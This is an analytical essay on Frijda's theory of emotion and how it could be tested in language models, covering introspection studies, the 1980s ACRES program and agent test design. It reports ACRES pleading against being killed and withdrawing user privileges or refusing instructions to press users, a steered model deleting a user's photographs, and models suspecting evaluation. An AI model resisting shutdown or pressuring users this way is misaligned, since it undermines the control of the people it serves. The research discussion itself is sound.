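Comparing real and test runs would be harder if the model suspected a test in nearly every run. Suppose it considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation. A researcher who wanted 50 runs without that suspicion would need about 1,250 in all, and those 50 might be unusual in other ways, for instance because the model had reasoned less before acting. Some of the other runs might still be useful, since considering that it might be in an evaluation is weaker than concluding that it is.

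A better test of Frijda's law would keep the model's stated belief the same and change only how vivid the event is, as the printed cover did for the woman. In one group of runs, the model could read a single line saying that the replacement will happen at five o'clock. In another, it could read the executive's full correspondence about the replacement, which would add no information about the time, the reason or what the assistant could do. If the model were equally confident in both groups that the replacement was real, but broke off its other work more often after reading the correspondence, a simple calculation of what it stood to lose would not explain the difference. Researchers would still have to check that the correspondence had not distracted the model just because it was longer, for example by giving a third group equally detailed emails about replacing the office printers.

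## Weighing reports of feeling

Asking the woman is the quickest way to find out whether she is angry. If she says she is furious, a judge has to decide what her answer adds to the evidence from her version history and emails. That depends on what she is aware of when she feels furious and how well she can put it into words.

### Feeling as awareness of readiness

In *The Emotions*, Frijda described emotional experience as largely an experience of the situation. When the woman rereads her colleague's message, she finds it outrageous, and she need not be thinking about herself. In *Modeling emotion*, Frijda and Moffat (1994) gave readiness an equal place, describing emotional feelings as awareness of changes in readiness and of the events that cause them. Frijda also counted pleasure and displeasure as essential to emotional experience. Her fury would then have three parts: the message looks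 outrageous, it is unpleasant to think about, and she feels an urge to confront him.

In *Emotion experience* (2005), Frijda argued that other theorists described emotional feelings so differently because the experiences themselves differ, depending on what people attend to and how. His chapter *Feelings* illustrates this with grief. A widow who attends to the world finds it empty, while one who attends to herself finds that part of her is missing. People can also be immersed in an emotion or observe it with some detachment. Frijda thought that people are mostly immersed during an emotional event, and take in its meaning as a whole without separating their judgement of the event from their urge to act.

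In the 2014 interview with Scarantino, Frijda still connected feelings mainly with action readiness, but he traced some, such as the feeling of having succeeded or failed, to how an action turns out. He also thought that feelings themselves shift attention, guide action and help people regulate what they do.

### Having a feeling and noticing it

Frijda took much of this from Lambie and Marcel's *Consciousness and the varieties of emotion experience* (2002), which distinguishes having an experience (first-order) from being aware that one has it (second-order). The philosopher Peter Goldie described a driver who swerves to avoid an accident and realises only when the car has stopped, from his sweat and white knuckles, that he was afraid. While he was swerving, he attended to the road and not to his fear.

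"Unconscious emotion" can therefore mean an emotional experience that a person doesn't notice, or an emotion with no experience at all. A man who shouts "I am not angry" while slamming the door could be an example of either. He could also be lying, or he may use "angry" only for something more violent.

Asking a man what happened and what he feels like doing can reveal more than asking whether he is angry. If he answers that his brother is impossible and that he has to get out of the house before he says something, he has described his appraisal and his action readiness quite accurately, even if he still denies being angry. If he can't describe either, he may have no experience to report, or he may be too upset to attend to it. The paper *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, since attention may process emotional information fully, partly or not at all.

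Frijda also cited experiments with masked pictures as evidence of unconscious emotion. An experimenter flashes a picture of an attractive girl and covers it with another image so quickly that the viewer doesn't notice the first picture. The viewer may then find a plain square pleasant. But the viewer feels this pleasantness and is unaware only of its source. The driver is a better case, because he was afraid of something he could see and acted on his fear.

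Lambie later argued that people have to notice an emotion before it can play a rational part in their decisions, since only then can they hold it back. On this view, the man can't decide to spare the door until he knows he is angry. Frijda's account of restraint makes this less certain, because a second impulse, such as the wish not to wake the baby, could stop his hand without his noticing either one.

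### Where feelings and urges part

Relief is a problem for the view that feelings reflect readiness. Someone who hears that a lump is harmless may feel intensely relieved without wanting to do anything. Frijda could answer that relief is the awareness of readiness falling away, since his definition includes a loss of inclination. This is plausible for relief, because the person was tense a minute earlier and an observer could have seen the tension. It is less convincing for the quiet pleasure of sitting in a garden, where nothing has fallen away and the only evidence of readiness is the feeling that readiness is supposed to explain.

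People can also feel very different things while ready to do the same thing. Shame and awe, for example, can both involve readiness to submit, so readiness alone can't account for how an emotion feels. Frijda's full view allows for the difference, because an ashamed person sees a fault in themselves and finds it painful, while a person in awe sees something great outside them.

Reisenzein and Döring (2009), in *Ten Perspectives on Emotional Experience*, argue that a theory can explain differences in feeling by adding thoughts to feelings only if thoughts themselves feel like something, and many philosophers deny that beliefs do. Reisenzein and Döring suggest that emotions may differ less in how they feel than people suppose. Joy, pride and gratitude may all feel like pleasure and differ mainly in what causes them. If so, when the woman says she is "hurt" and not "angry", she may be telling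 the judge more about how she sees the theft than about a distinct sensation.

They also object to identifying emotions with action tendencies because the two have different objects. A frightened man wants to flee, but what he fears is the dog. This objection works against the simple claim that fear is a desire to flee, but it is weaker against Frijda's account of experience, in which the man is aware both of the dog as dangerous and of his urge to get away from it.

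Urges can also go unfelt, as the driver's did. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) sampled people's inner experience at many random moments and often found no feeling present. If the woman reports feeling nothing when her phone buzzes at eleven on Thursday, she may have been thinking about a footnote. A judge shouldn't conclude from one such report that her anger has gone.

William James held in the late nineteenth century that an emotional feeling is the sensation of bodily changes. On this view, the woman's anger is her awareness of her pounding heart and tightening jaw. James's view overlaps with Frijda's, since a tightened jaw may be part of getting ready to attack. But James's theory doesn't explain how a heart pounding with anger differs from one pounding after a run, or how a sensation in the chest could be about a colleague. Reisenzein and Döring add that bodily sensations match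 emotional experiences much less closely than the theory requires. Frijda thought people feel that their body is in a particular state only when they step back and examine themselves.

### When a report counts as evidence

If people can have urges they don't notice, and can notice feelings that come with little urge to act, then a report of feeling isn't a direct measure of action readiness. A practical rule is to count the report as evidence of readiness only where it predicts behaviour better than the situation alone does.

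Suppose 100 people each learn that a colleague has taken credit for their work, and 50 of them confront the colleague within a week. A judge who knows only what the colleague did can only guess who will do so, and will get 50 people right. Now suppose a researcher asked all 100 how they felt before any of them acted, and half said they were furious while half said they didn't mind. If 40 of the furious people and 10 of the others confront the colleague, a judge who goes by the reports will get 80 people right. If 25 from each group do so, the reports don't help the judge predict what people were ready to do, even if everyone who said they were furious meant it.

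The judge has to include in "the situation" everything an outsider could know. If the colleague has done this to some of the people before, they may be more likely both to say they are furious and to confront him. Their reports would then seem informative only because the judge had left out the history. The judge also has to count small signs as behaviour, such as rereading the message, because a furious person may decide against a confrontation. It is better to ask people in private, because someone who has told the whole office that she is furious may feel obliged to act furious.

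### Language models that talk about feelings

The rule matters more for language models, because they have learned from training how people talk about feelings. If a user rejects a model's answer ten times and the model writes that it is frustrated, almost anyone would expect that response at that point. The report counts as evidence only if it contains information that nobody could get from the conversation alone.

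Researchers can arrange this by changing a model's internal state without changing the conversation. Lindsey did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025) by adding the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations. He had told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" in this way, and he asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. In other trials he injected nothing. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of the trials with an injection and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

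With rates like these, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. If the model says yes in 20 of 100 trials with an injection and in none of 100 trials without one, every yes is correct, but 80 of its 180 no answers are wrong.

Lindsey's model also reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything that the concept could have influenced, so it wasn't just inferring the injection from its own words. Lindsey was more doubtful about details such as the model's description of an injected thought as "overly intense", which may have been embellishment because the prompt had encouraged it to talk that way.

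Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's own internal activity, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. It often labeled them correctly, which they took as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the input alone, without the later activity that the labels came from. For one kind of label, these classifiers matched or beat the model. The model's answers therefore fail the rule, since the situation alone was enough to predict the labels.

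Models do better at describing tendencies they have learned. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples in which it chose risky options over safe ones, without any text that described the choices as risky. When later asked about itself, the model said it was inclined to take risks. The trained and untrained versions were asked the same question, so the question can't explain why their answers differed, and each version's answers matched its behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi cite a related result by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Such reports satisfy the rule, though they concern lasting dispositions and not a state of readiness that an event has just produced.

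This kind of self-description may be narrow. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with the smallest available type of adjustment to a model's weights, and a single direction in the model's activations reproduced most of the effect. They also found that models represented it separately for different tasks. A model that correctly describes itself as a gambler may therefore still be wrong about whether it is frustrated.

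### Asking a model to rate its state

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested reports of feeling more directly. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. After every turn they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with probes, simple measures that read a state from a model's internal activations. Unlike earlier researchers, they read the probes both before and after the question.

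Before the question, ratings and probes were only weakly related. Over the ten turns, the probes for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were positively related, the probe explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings. After the question, it explained 13.6 per cent.

The question itself had changed the state, moving the probe's reading by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it by about as much. Naming an emotion can similarly change it in people. If the judge asks the man at the door whether he is angry, the man may calm down or become angrier, and his answer then describes a state that the question helped to produce.

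Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings weren't invented. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for the state being rated in only 9 of the 32, so a model's rating of its happiness might reflect how interested it was. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's.

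*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites Martorell and Bianchi as finding that self-reports track probed states in some models but only weakly in Gemma 3. The difference between models matters less to a judge than the difference between before and after the question, because a judge wants to know what state the model was in before anyone asked. Larger models did no better in this respect, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

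### A state that changes behaviour and goes unreported

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, applied the practical rule in an experiment. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction while models from the Llama and Qwen families answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The injection also altered what the models wrote, so they could have detected it from their own text. In a control condition, he therefore removed the injection and showed the model only its own altered answer.

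The models almost never reported the pain. Across 52,920 reports from the smaller models, the presence of the state raised the rate of correct answers by less than 2.5 percentage points over the control in 106 of 108 conditions. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active while the model answered made little difference.

Yet the state was present, even though the model's reports gave no sign of it. A probe could tell it from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy as the model began its answer. The state also affected what the model did. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction, against 16 to 29 per cent under sadness.

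"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When the models completed the words "I feel", the direction made them write that they were guilty, ashamed or worthless. None of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain, so a model that denied being in pain might have been right. But this can't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed.

### Accuracy and consciousness

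Ferrara also trained the models to report the injected state. After training on 80 tasks, a small addition to the weights let most of the versions he tested name the state correctly on every new task. It would be strange to conclude that this brief training had made them conscious, or that they had been unconscious before it. A phone accurately reports its battery charge, but few people think it feels tired when the charge is low.

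Inaccurate reports are also poor evidence that experience is absent. A baby can't report its pain, and the man at the door denies his anger. If Lambie and Marcel are right, a person can have an experience without the second-order awareness needed to report it, so a model's failure to report a state leaves open whether it experiences anything. Frijda did not claim to know what makes experience possible, and told Scarantino that this was one of three main problems for future research. He also said that "the world would be dull without conscious experience", though he couldn't make his reasons for thinking so very clear to himself.

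## Building the theory into a program: ACRES and WILL

In the 1980s Swagerman, a doctoral student in Frijda's group in Amsterdam, wrote a program called ACRES, the Artificial Concern Realisation System. ACRES could name its own states from the start because Swagerman had written a procedure for doing so, whereas Ferrara had to train language models before they would name a state he had put into them. Swagerman described ACRES in his dissertation and, with Frijda, in *Can computers feel?* (1987), which took its title from a lecture Frijda gave in 1980.

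ACRES is a useful case because its workings can be inspected. Anyone with the source code can look up its concerns, whereas a judge has to collect evidence from years of the woman's life to learn hers.

### A database interface with concerns

ACRES gave people access to a database, which happened to contain knowledge about emotions. *Analysis of a model of emotions* (Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, 1993), a close study of how the program behaved, lists these concerns in order of importance:

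1. staying alive, which meant that the user did not shut the program down
2. prompt input, without long waits between commands
3. accurate input, with few spelling mistakes
4. varied input, so that the user made full use of the program
5. answering the user's queries
6. switching debugging, a display of the program's internal variables, on or off

Suppose a user goes for coffee and types the next command ten minutes later. ACRES compares this event with the condition attached to each of its concerns, and the long wait matches its concern for prompt input. If the match is strong enough, the program sends its planner the reaction attached to that concern, which is a goal such as getting the user to hurry. The planner then looks for an action to achieve it. ACRES prints "YOU KEEP ME WAITING TOO LONG!" alongside its ordinary answer to the command. It prints all its emotional messages in capital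 letters.

These messages show the user what state the program is in, and they are also meant to change how the user behaves. If the user ignores them, ACRES gradually withdraws privileges, first the right to change the database and then the right to read it. According to the summary that UCSD reproduces, the program could also interrupt its current task, change the user's share of its resources and refuse instructions.

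### A session with the program

Moffat and colleagues published a session in which a user tried to bore ACRES. The program greeted him as Dave, so he was presumably David Moffat. He looked up a concept, switched debugging on, and then typed the command for switching it off seven times in a row, sometimes after keeping the program waiting. ACRES asked him to type faster and to be more interesting. He did neither, and the program came to treat him as an unfriendly threat.

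When he asked the program to name its last emotion, it listed self-hatred at 89 per cent of maximum intensity, anger at 88 and disgust at 79. Anger and disgust are plausible names for a response to someone who ignores every request, but self-hatred is harder to understand because the complaints had all been about Dave. Moffat and colleagues thought the program's names for its emotions mostly fitted its behaviour, but they left the details of the naming procedure to Swagerman's dissertation and didn't explain the self-hatred.

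Dave looked up the concept again and then typed "kill". A user had to enter this command twice to end the session, and after the first time ACRES always printed a plea, which began "Please, do not let me die!" and included an instruction to type "live". Dave sent the debugging command again instead. ACRES printed the plea again, with an outburst that Moffat and colleagues found unusually aggressive for someone asking a favour. When Dave typed "live", ACRES printed a message thanking him and wishing him a very happy life.

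Moffat and colleagues report that the program's behaviour felt quite plausible and that its complaints seemed to make people type faster. They call this evidence informal. It shows that the messages affected users, but a sign saying "Please hurry" might have had the same effect, and a plea for life is likely to move people whatever produces it.

### Thirteen requirements

To assess ACRES more systematically, Moffat and colleagues listed thirteen features that one might hope to find in any model of emotion. The table describes each feature in plain words and gives the verdict Moffat and colleagues reached.

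| Requirement | Did ACRES meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It has some task other than being emotional. | Yes, it serves a database. |
| 2. It acts autonomously in an environment it only partly controls, preferably a real one. | Yes, its environment is the user. |
| 3. It can change its environment to suit its concerns. | Yes, it can shut the user out. |
| 4. It keeps an internal record of which emotions it goes through. | Yes |
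| 5. Its emotions affect its outward behaviour appropriately. | Yes, though mainly through separate messages |
| 6. It has at least one concern. | Yes |
| 7. It has several concerns, which can conflict. | Yes |
| 8. Some concerns are more important than others. | Yes |
| 9. Its concerns make sense for its task. | Yes, fairly well |
| 10. An important concern draws it away from less important activity, and an equally important one at least distracts it. | Yes, to the extent that the plea for its life shows |
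| 11. It spends less effort on minor concerns than on major ones. | Partly |
| 12. It recognises urgency, acting at once when it must and planning when it has time. | No |
| 13. Its emotions vary in intensity. | No |

The program reported its anger as a percentage, but its angry message to a user who typed too slowly was always the same. High and low anger would therefore have looked alike from outside, which helps explain the last verdict.

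Moffat wrote the requirements after Swagerman had finished the program, which the paper admits is somewhat circular. It helps a little that Moffat hadn't programmed ACRES himself, but requirements written with a finished program in view are still likely to suit it, so the ten passes out of thirteen are less informative than the faults.

Moffat and colleagues identify the tenth requirement with Frijda's control precedence. Their evidence is that ACRES kept pleading despite a new command. A simple ranking of goals explains this kind of persistence. Staying alive was first on the list and debugging last, and ACRES stopped pleading as soon as Dave typed "live". Nothing in the session shows the program departing from its own ranking, as the woman does when she keeps reopening a message she has decided to ignore. The session also does not test the second half of the requirement, because no equally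 important concern competed with staying alive.

### What the program's faults revealed

Users noticed that ACRES could be angry at one command and happy at the next. Moffat and colleagues attributed this partly to its lack of a body. In people, the chemistry of the blood and brain changes more slowly than thoughts do, which gives moods some inertia. Their colleague Raccuglia had proposed adding inertia to ACRES with a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its earlier activity back into itself.

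Moffat and colleagues thought the program's lack of memory mattered more. ACRES kept almost no record of what had just happened, and they thought that even storing its current goals for a few seconds would steady its moods. It could then have compared those goals with what actually happened. If a complaint had failed to speed Dave up, its anger would have grown, and it would have calmed down only once he typed faster.

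This fault matters for control precedence because an agent can't return to an unfinished aim after an interruption unless it keeps some record of the aim. ACRES's complaints persisted during the session largely because Dave kept giving it reason to complain.

Frijda had already considered mood as another way for an emotional effect to carry over from one event to the next. In the 1984 model by den Uyl and Frijda, the planner has rules that propose plans, rules that look for ways the plans could fail, and rules that revise them. They suggested that an elated mood gives priority to the rules that propose plans, and a depressed mood to those that find fault. They cited an experiment by Isen and Nowicki in which people who had seen a funny film came up with more ideas for a creative problem and solved it more often. On this account, a bad mood would affect how the program dealt with the next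 user as well as the one who caused it.

A second fault appeared when someone typed the same command repeatedly but quickly. ACRES would print "YOU DO NOT KEEP ME WAITING. FINE!" together with "YOU PUT TOO LITTLE VARIETY IN YOUR INSTRUCTIONS!" Praising and scolding someone at the same moment tends to cancel both effects and leaves the person confused, though the mixed emotions themselves were not a fault, since people often have them.

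Moffat and colleagues traced this to the planner, which worked as a closed subroutine. It took a goal from a concern and returned a plan, which no other part of the program could examine until it was finished. The planner checked whether the plan was feasible, but not whether any step would damage a concern other than the one it served. The fast-input concern therefore led to praise and the varied-input concern to a scolding, each through a plan that was sound on its own.

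Their main remedy was to let every concern evaluate plans while the planner is still building them, which they called the "motivational visibility" of the planner. In the published session, for example, ACRES was aggressive towards Dave just after he first typed "kill". If the program had checked the aggressive message against its concern for staying alive, it could have predicted that the message might annoy Dave, the only person who could type "kill" again. It could then have dropped the message or made it more polite.

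Moffat and colleagues used the same idea to explain how people regulate their emotions. In their example, an employee has an incompetent and obnoxious boss. The employee may stay angry but, by an effort of will, tell the boss that he is a very good chap. Or the employee may come to judge the boss less harshly, which weakens the anger itself, and perhaps kick the cat that evening. Either way, the employee has to foresee what an honest outburst would lead to, and that prospect has to affect something else they care about, such as keeping the job.

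This is close to the account of restraint that Frijda and colleagues gave twenty years later, in which a second state of readiness holds back the first. In the version for programs, the second state is set off by a possible action of the agent's own, which the agent evaluates before carrying it out. The later account leaves this trigger vague. But Moffat and colleagues only proposed the change, so they had no results showing that such a program would restrain itself sensibly. Checking every step against many concerns might also lead it to reject every plan and do nothing.

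They also wanted concerns to respond to other kinds of predictions, including what other agents might do and what events might occur. Hope and fear are about the future, so an agent needs some expectation of the future to have them. Surprise also depends on prediction, since all events are equally unexpected to an agent that anticipates nothing. The agent should also track how confident it is in its predictions, because it is more surprising when a confident prediction fails than when a hesitant one does. A program without expectations cannot follow Frijda's law of change.

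A third fault was that ACRES was predictable. It had only one complaint about slow typing and could not detect whether the complaint had worked, so it had no reason to look for a better one. An observer can infer an agent's aims by blocking its first attempt and watching for a second, but this test would have revealed little about ACRES beyond the gradual loss of privileges.

Moffat and colleagues suggested that an agent should try a quick reaction first, watch the result, and plan more carefully if the reaction fails. To know when it has time to plan, the agent needs what they called a sense of time. It has to estimate how urgent the situation is and how long its possible actions and its own thinking will take. They admitted that this is surprisingly hard, because often the only way to find out how long a procedure will take is to run it.

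### When a motive becomes an emotion

The most important fault for Frijda's theory was in the source code. ACRES treated its first four concerns as emotional and the last two, answering queries and switching debugging, as unemotional. Moffat and colleagues found that the two groups differed only in importance, and they called the threshold between them arbitrary. If the threshold had been slightly higher, dull input might no longer have counted as emotional, even though neither the input nor the concern had changed. The program therefore had no real distinction between emotion and other motivation, a fault that Beaudoin and Sloman had already criticized in the theory.

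In reply, Moffat and colleagues proposed a new distinction between motives and emotions, based on what happens when the usual way of satisfying a concern fails. An animal that needs food becomes hungry and goes looking for some. At this point it has only a motive. If it finds no food in the usual place, the same concern may also produce emotions. The animal may become angry or more determined, then frustrated, and finally despairing. If someone offers it food just as it is giving up, it will be enormously relieved, even if it feels no hungrier than when it set out.

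On this proposal, an agent first tries its habitual response, which takes little effort. An emotion arises only if that response fails, or if the agent expects it to fail, has little confidence in it, or sees that it has little control over the situation. The emotion then rouses the whole system to deal with the problem. According to Moffat and colleagues, habitual and emotional responses differ in how much they demand of the agent's resources, including physical and mental effort. They wrote that the crudest measure of mental effort in a computer is processor time.

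Suppose authors' names often go missing at the woman's office, and an email to the production desk always gets them restored the same day. If she takes the missing name for another such slip, the proposal predicts that she will send the email and carry on working without any emotion. If the desk replies that her colleague asked them to leave her name off, the routine has failed and she may become angry. A judge could therefore look at how reliable she thought the remedy was, as well as how much she valued the credit.

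But people also react emotionally when they know that the remedy will work. The woman might be furious that her colleague tried to steal the report even if she was certain that her name would be back on it by five o'clock. A defender could say that the email restores her credit but does not address the insult, for which she has no routine. This is plausible, but one can always find another concern that the routine did not satisfy, so the defender would have to say beforehand which concern it was supposed to serve. Joy is a more serious difficulty because it can occur when no routine has failed. For example, the woman may be delighted if a stranger returns her lost wallet before she has missed it.

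Effort is also a poor guide to whether a state is an emotion. Suppose a database's index is broken and a program has to search every record to answer a query. Its quick method has failed, it is using far more processor time than usual, and answering queries is one of its concerns. Few people would call the search an emotion. Moffat and colleagues could answer that a real emotion takes up the attention of the whole system, but then they would be relying on control precedence again. Failed routines seem more useful for explaining when emotions tend to arise than for defining them. In a summary of the theory published a year later, Frijda and Moffat do not mention routines.

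### WILL and the blocks world

Frijda and Moffat then designed another program, WILL, with a structure better suited to some of these remedies. It consists of semi-independent modules that run in parallel and communicate through a blackboard, a shared store of information that each module can read and add to. If a planner posts its unfinished plans there, other modules can respond before it completes them.

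WILL was also meant to check events for relevance to its concerns while it carried on with its tasks. Suppose such a program is halfway through a long search when the user types "kill". One module can continue searching while another compares the command with the program's concerns and posts the result. The threat to the program's survival then competes with the search task for attention, much as in Simon's interrupt system. Frijda and Moffat also allowed the program to suppress the emotion in favour of the task. *Where there's a Will there's an agent* (Moffat and Frijda, 1995) defmined relevance and attention formally and based the program's control of its own activity on them. The design combined planning with quick reactions, and Moffat and Frijda kept it as simple as they could.

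It is less clear how much of WILL ever ran than how much of ACRES did. Frijda and Moffat described WILL as under development in 1994, and in their mainly theoretical 1995 paper they briefly described a first implementation. By 1997 Moffat had a prototype model of emotion that he proposed to extend to personality. WILL is therefore better evidence of how Frijda and Moffat thought an emotional agent should be organised than of how such an agent behaves.

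In *Multiple Agents With Emotional Behaviour in The Blocks World*, the Liverpool computer scientists Allen and Bench-Capon described their plan to build Frijda's theory into two agents that could not talk. The agents would move blocks into a set pattern, sometimes as partners and sometimes as rivals. One might drop a block on the other, which would react. They wanted the reaction to show in movement because they thought that making a computer talk about its emotions invited fakery.

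Moffat and colleagues had left bodily arousal out of their account as uninteresting for a theory of thinking, but Allen and Bench-Capon tried to simulate it in their agents. They represented a faster heartbeat as a change in how quickly an agent acted, and sweating as a change in its grip on the blocks. The agents could also tremble and detect each other's trembling.

Their design specifies how an agent would decide whether to interrupt itself. The comparator module matches events to concerns and posts the resulting goals on a blackboard. The diagnoser works out whether the agent can achieve them, and the evaluator decides whether a new goal should displace the current one. If the new goal ranks far enough above the current one, as when a block is about to crush the agent, the evaluator interrupts at once. Otherwise it waits for the diagnoser. This would give the agents the sense of urgency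 that ACRES lacked, although the designer still has to decide how large the difference in rank must be.

Frijda supposed that an agent checks an event against all its concerns in parallel. As a necessary compromise, Allen and Bench-Capon planned to check them one at a time, starting with the most important, so their agent could be slow to react to a minor concern simply because it was checked last. Their paper describes a system they intended to build. UCSD lists a 1993 system by Allen, with a similar analyser, comparator and blackboard, as implementing part of Frijda's theory, so some of the design may have run.

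### What such programs can prove

To write the theory as a program, Frijda's group had to settle questions that a book can leave open. A reader of *The Emotions* might accept that important concerns produce emotions without asking how important they have to be. Swagerman had to supply a number, and the number had no theoretical basis. Similarly, few readers would have noticed that restraint requires the planner to check one concern's plans against another concern until ACRES praised and scolded someone at the same time. ACRES was valuable mostly because failures like these showed where the theory was incomplete.

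It isn't always clear, though, whether a failure comes from the theory or the program. The mood swings might show that Frijda had left out something important about memory, or only that Swagerman had not yet given the program a memory. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, recommend stating theories of emotion in a formal language independent of any particular program. Researchers could then see which of a program's features follow from the theory and which the programmer added to make it run.

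The programs are much weaker evidence that the theory is true of people. ACRES shows that a system organised roughly as Frijda described can produce behaviour that users find plausible, but a differently organised system might produce the same behaviour. For example, a program with no concerns could print a plea whenever someone typed "kill".

ACRES is also not evidence that concerns lead to control precedence by themselves. The program put its survival ahead of debugging because Swagerman had ranked them in that order, and it complained about slow typing because he had programmed it to. By Frijda's criteria for emotion, ACRES is best described as having concerns, in den Uyl and Frijda's sense of rules that compare a preferred state with the current one, and a rudimentary readiness to change what the user did, but its priorities were only the kind that any ranked list produces.

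Allen and Bench-Capon planned a somewhat more informative test. They meant to make the agents' concerns adjustable, so that they could change one and watch how it interacted with the rest. If strengthening an agent's concern for its own safety also made it worse at stacking blocks, or made it give way to its rival more often, that would be a consequence nobody had written in as a rule. An agent that had learned its priorities in training could provide stronger evidence still, because nobody would have set those priorities by hand.

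## Designing a test for a trained AI agent

A current AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. The program carries out each action the model chooses, such as opening a file, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Researchers could give such an agent a dull task, insert bad news halfway through and see whether responding to the news takes priority over the task. But Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give a reason to expect that no current model could pass this test.

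### Fixed passes and changing runs

Goldenberg and Gross hold that emotions involve interpreting a situation and also reorganising how a creature deals with it. When someone becomes afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they more readily remember whatever bears on the threat. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of the fear, and expect them to last longer than a reflex. A language model, however, produces each token, a word or piece of a word, in one pass through its network, and each pass is "computationally fixed in its structure". The same layers run in the same order whatever the text is about. On this view, a representation of fear affects what the model writes only in the way any other feature of the text would.

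Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They point out that a threatened group can narrow its attention and decide faster even though no single body contains the group's fear. They would accept evidence of a sustained reorganisation of attention, speed and motivation, which is close to what Frijda meant by control precedence. The question for an AI agent is whether the model's fixed forward pass prevents such a reorganisation.

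A trained model's attention can still change. For each new token, most language models compute how much weight to give each earlier one. Training fixes the rule for computing these weights, but the weights themselves depend on the text. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured them while a small Llama model wrote 200 replies to people describing emotional events. Tokens related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the other tokens in the user's message. This is modest evidence, because the other tokens presumably included many like "the" and "my", the emotion was the user's rather than the model's, and the whole message drew only 5.8 per cent of the model's attention. Bollepally and colleagues also caution that attention is not the same as causal influence on the reply.

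A better reply is that emotion would have to show in the whole run, from the start of a task to its end, and a run has no fixed course. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, agrees that nothing inside a single pass unfolds over time. But an agent's words and actions become part of its next input. If bad news leads it to open a folder, the folder's contents affect what it does next. When Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered a model's emotional state, the resulting biases accumulated over an agent's successive decisions. Speed can vary too, because a model may write two lines of reasoning before it acts or two hundred. And a brain's wiring changes little in the second it takes someone to become frightened, so fixed structure alone can't rule out fear.

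The objection still limits what a test can show. A model can't stop in the middle of a pass, so researchers have to look for interruptions between tokens or between steps. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that the model retains nothing from one call to the next except what the program puts back into its text. A person may stay on edge after forgetting what upset them, but if the program deleted every trace of the bad news, the agent should behave as if the news had never come. A single anguished answer therefore can't show control precedence, and any readiness can persist only through a written record.

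Frijda's theory can allow for this. Frijda and colleagues thought that an impulsive action needs no separate representation of its goal, because the agent keeps seeing or picturing the event until it has finished acting. An AI agent's record could keep the event available to it in much the same way.

### What could count as a concern

The news used in the test has to be bad for the particular agent being tested. A prompt that begins "Your goal is to protect the museum's recordings" gives the model a goal only while the prompt is present. A concern, in Frijda's sense, is more lasting, so researchers need a preference that the model shows even when the prompt doesn't supply it.

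Models do bring some dispositions with them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 agent runs and found stable differences between models after allowing for the task and the surrounding software. But a habit such as checking files twice need not involve a preference.

Researchers usually look for a model's preferences by offering it many pairs of outcomes and fitting a scale of values to its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make such choices either with no writing task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The writing task affected the choices far more than rewording the question did. The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if two of one outcome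 were worth one of another when a model was writing an essay, it might take about five when the model was writing a video script. Researchers should therefore test a preference between outcomes that are far apart on the scale.

Even a stable ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the models' further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to do better, because the work they produced when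 urged to do well beat work from ordinary prompts 76.8 per cent of the time.

The models did worse work when the sponsor promised something harmful than when it promised nothing, which suggests that they took the sponsor seriously. If they hadn't, Frijda's law of apparent reality would predict that its promises had little effect. Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, so a preference could still affect behaviour in other ways. Their result is still a good reason not to treat choices between hypothetical outcomes as proof that a model has a concern.

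For the test, a model should count as having a concern if it acts on the preference in many unrelated prompts, including some where nobody mentions or rewards it, and gives something up to do so. Zare argues for a stricter condition, that an agent's states need stakes of their own, and suggests giving the agent a budget of tool calls that really runs out. This would be a more convincing stake than a sentence about running out of calls, which the model could ignore. But it is awkward to use here because losing calls would also affect the task.

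### Interrupting a run

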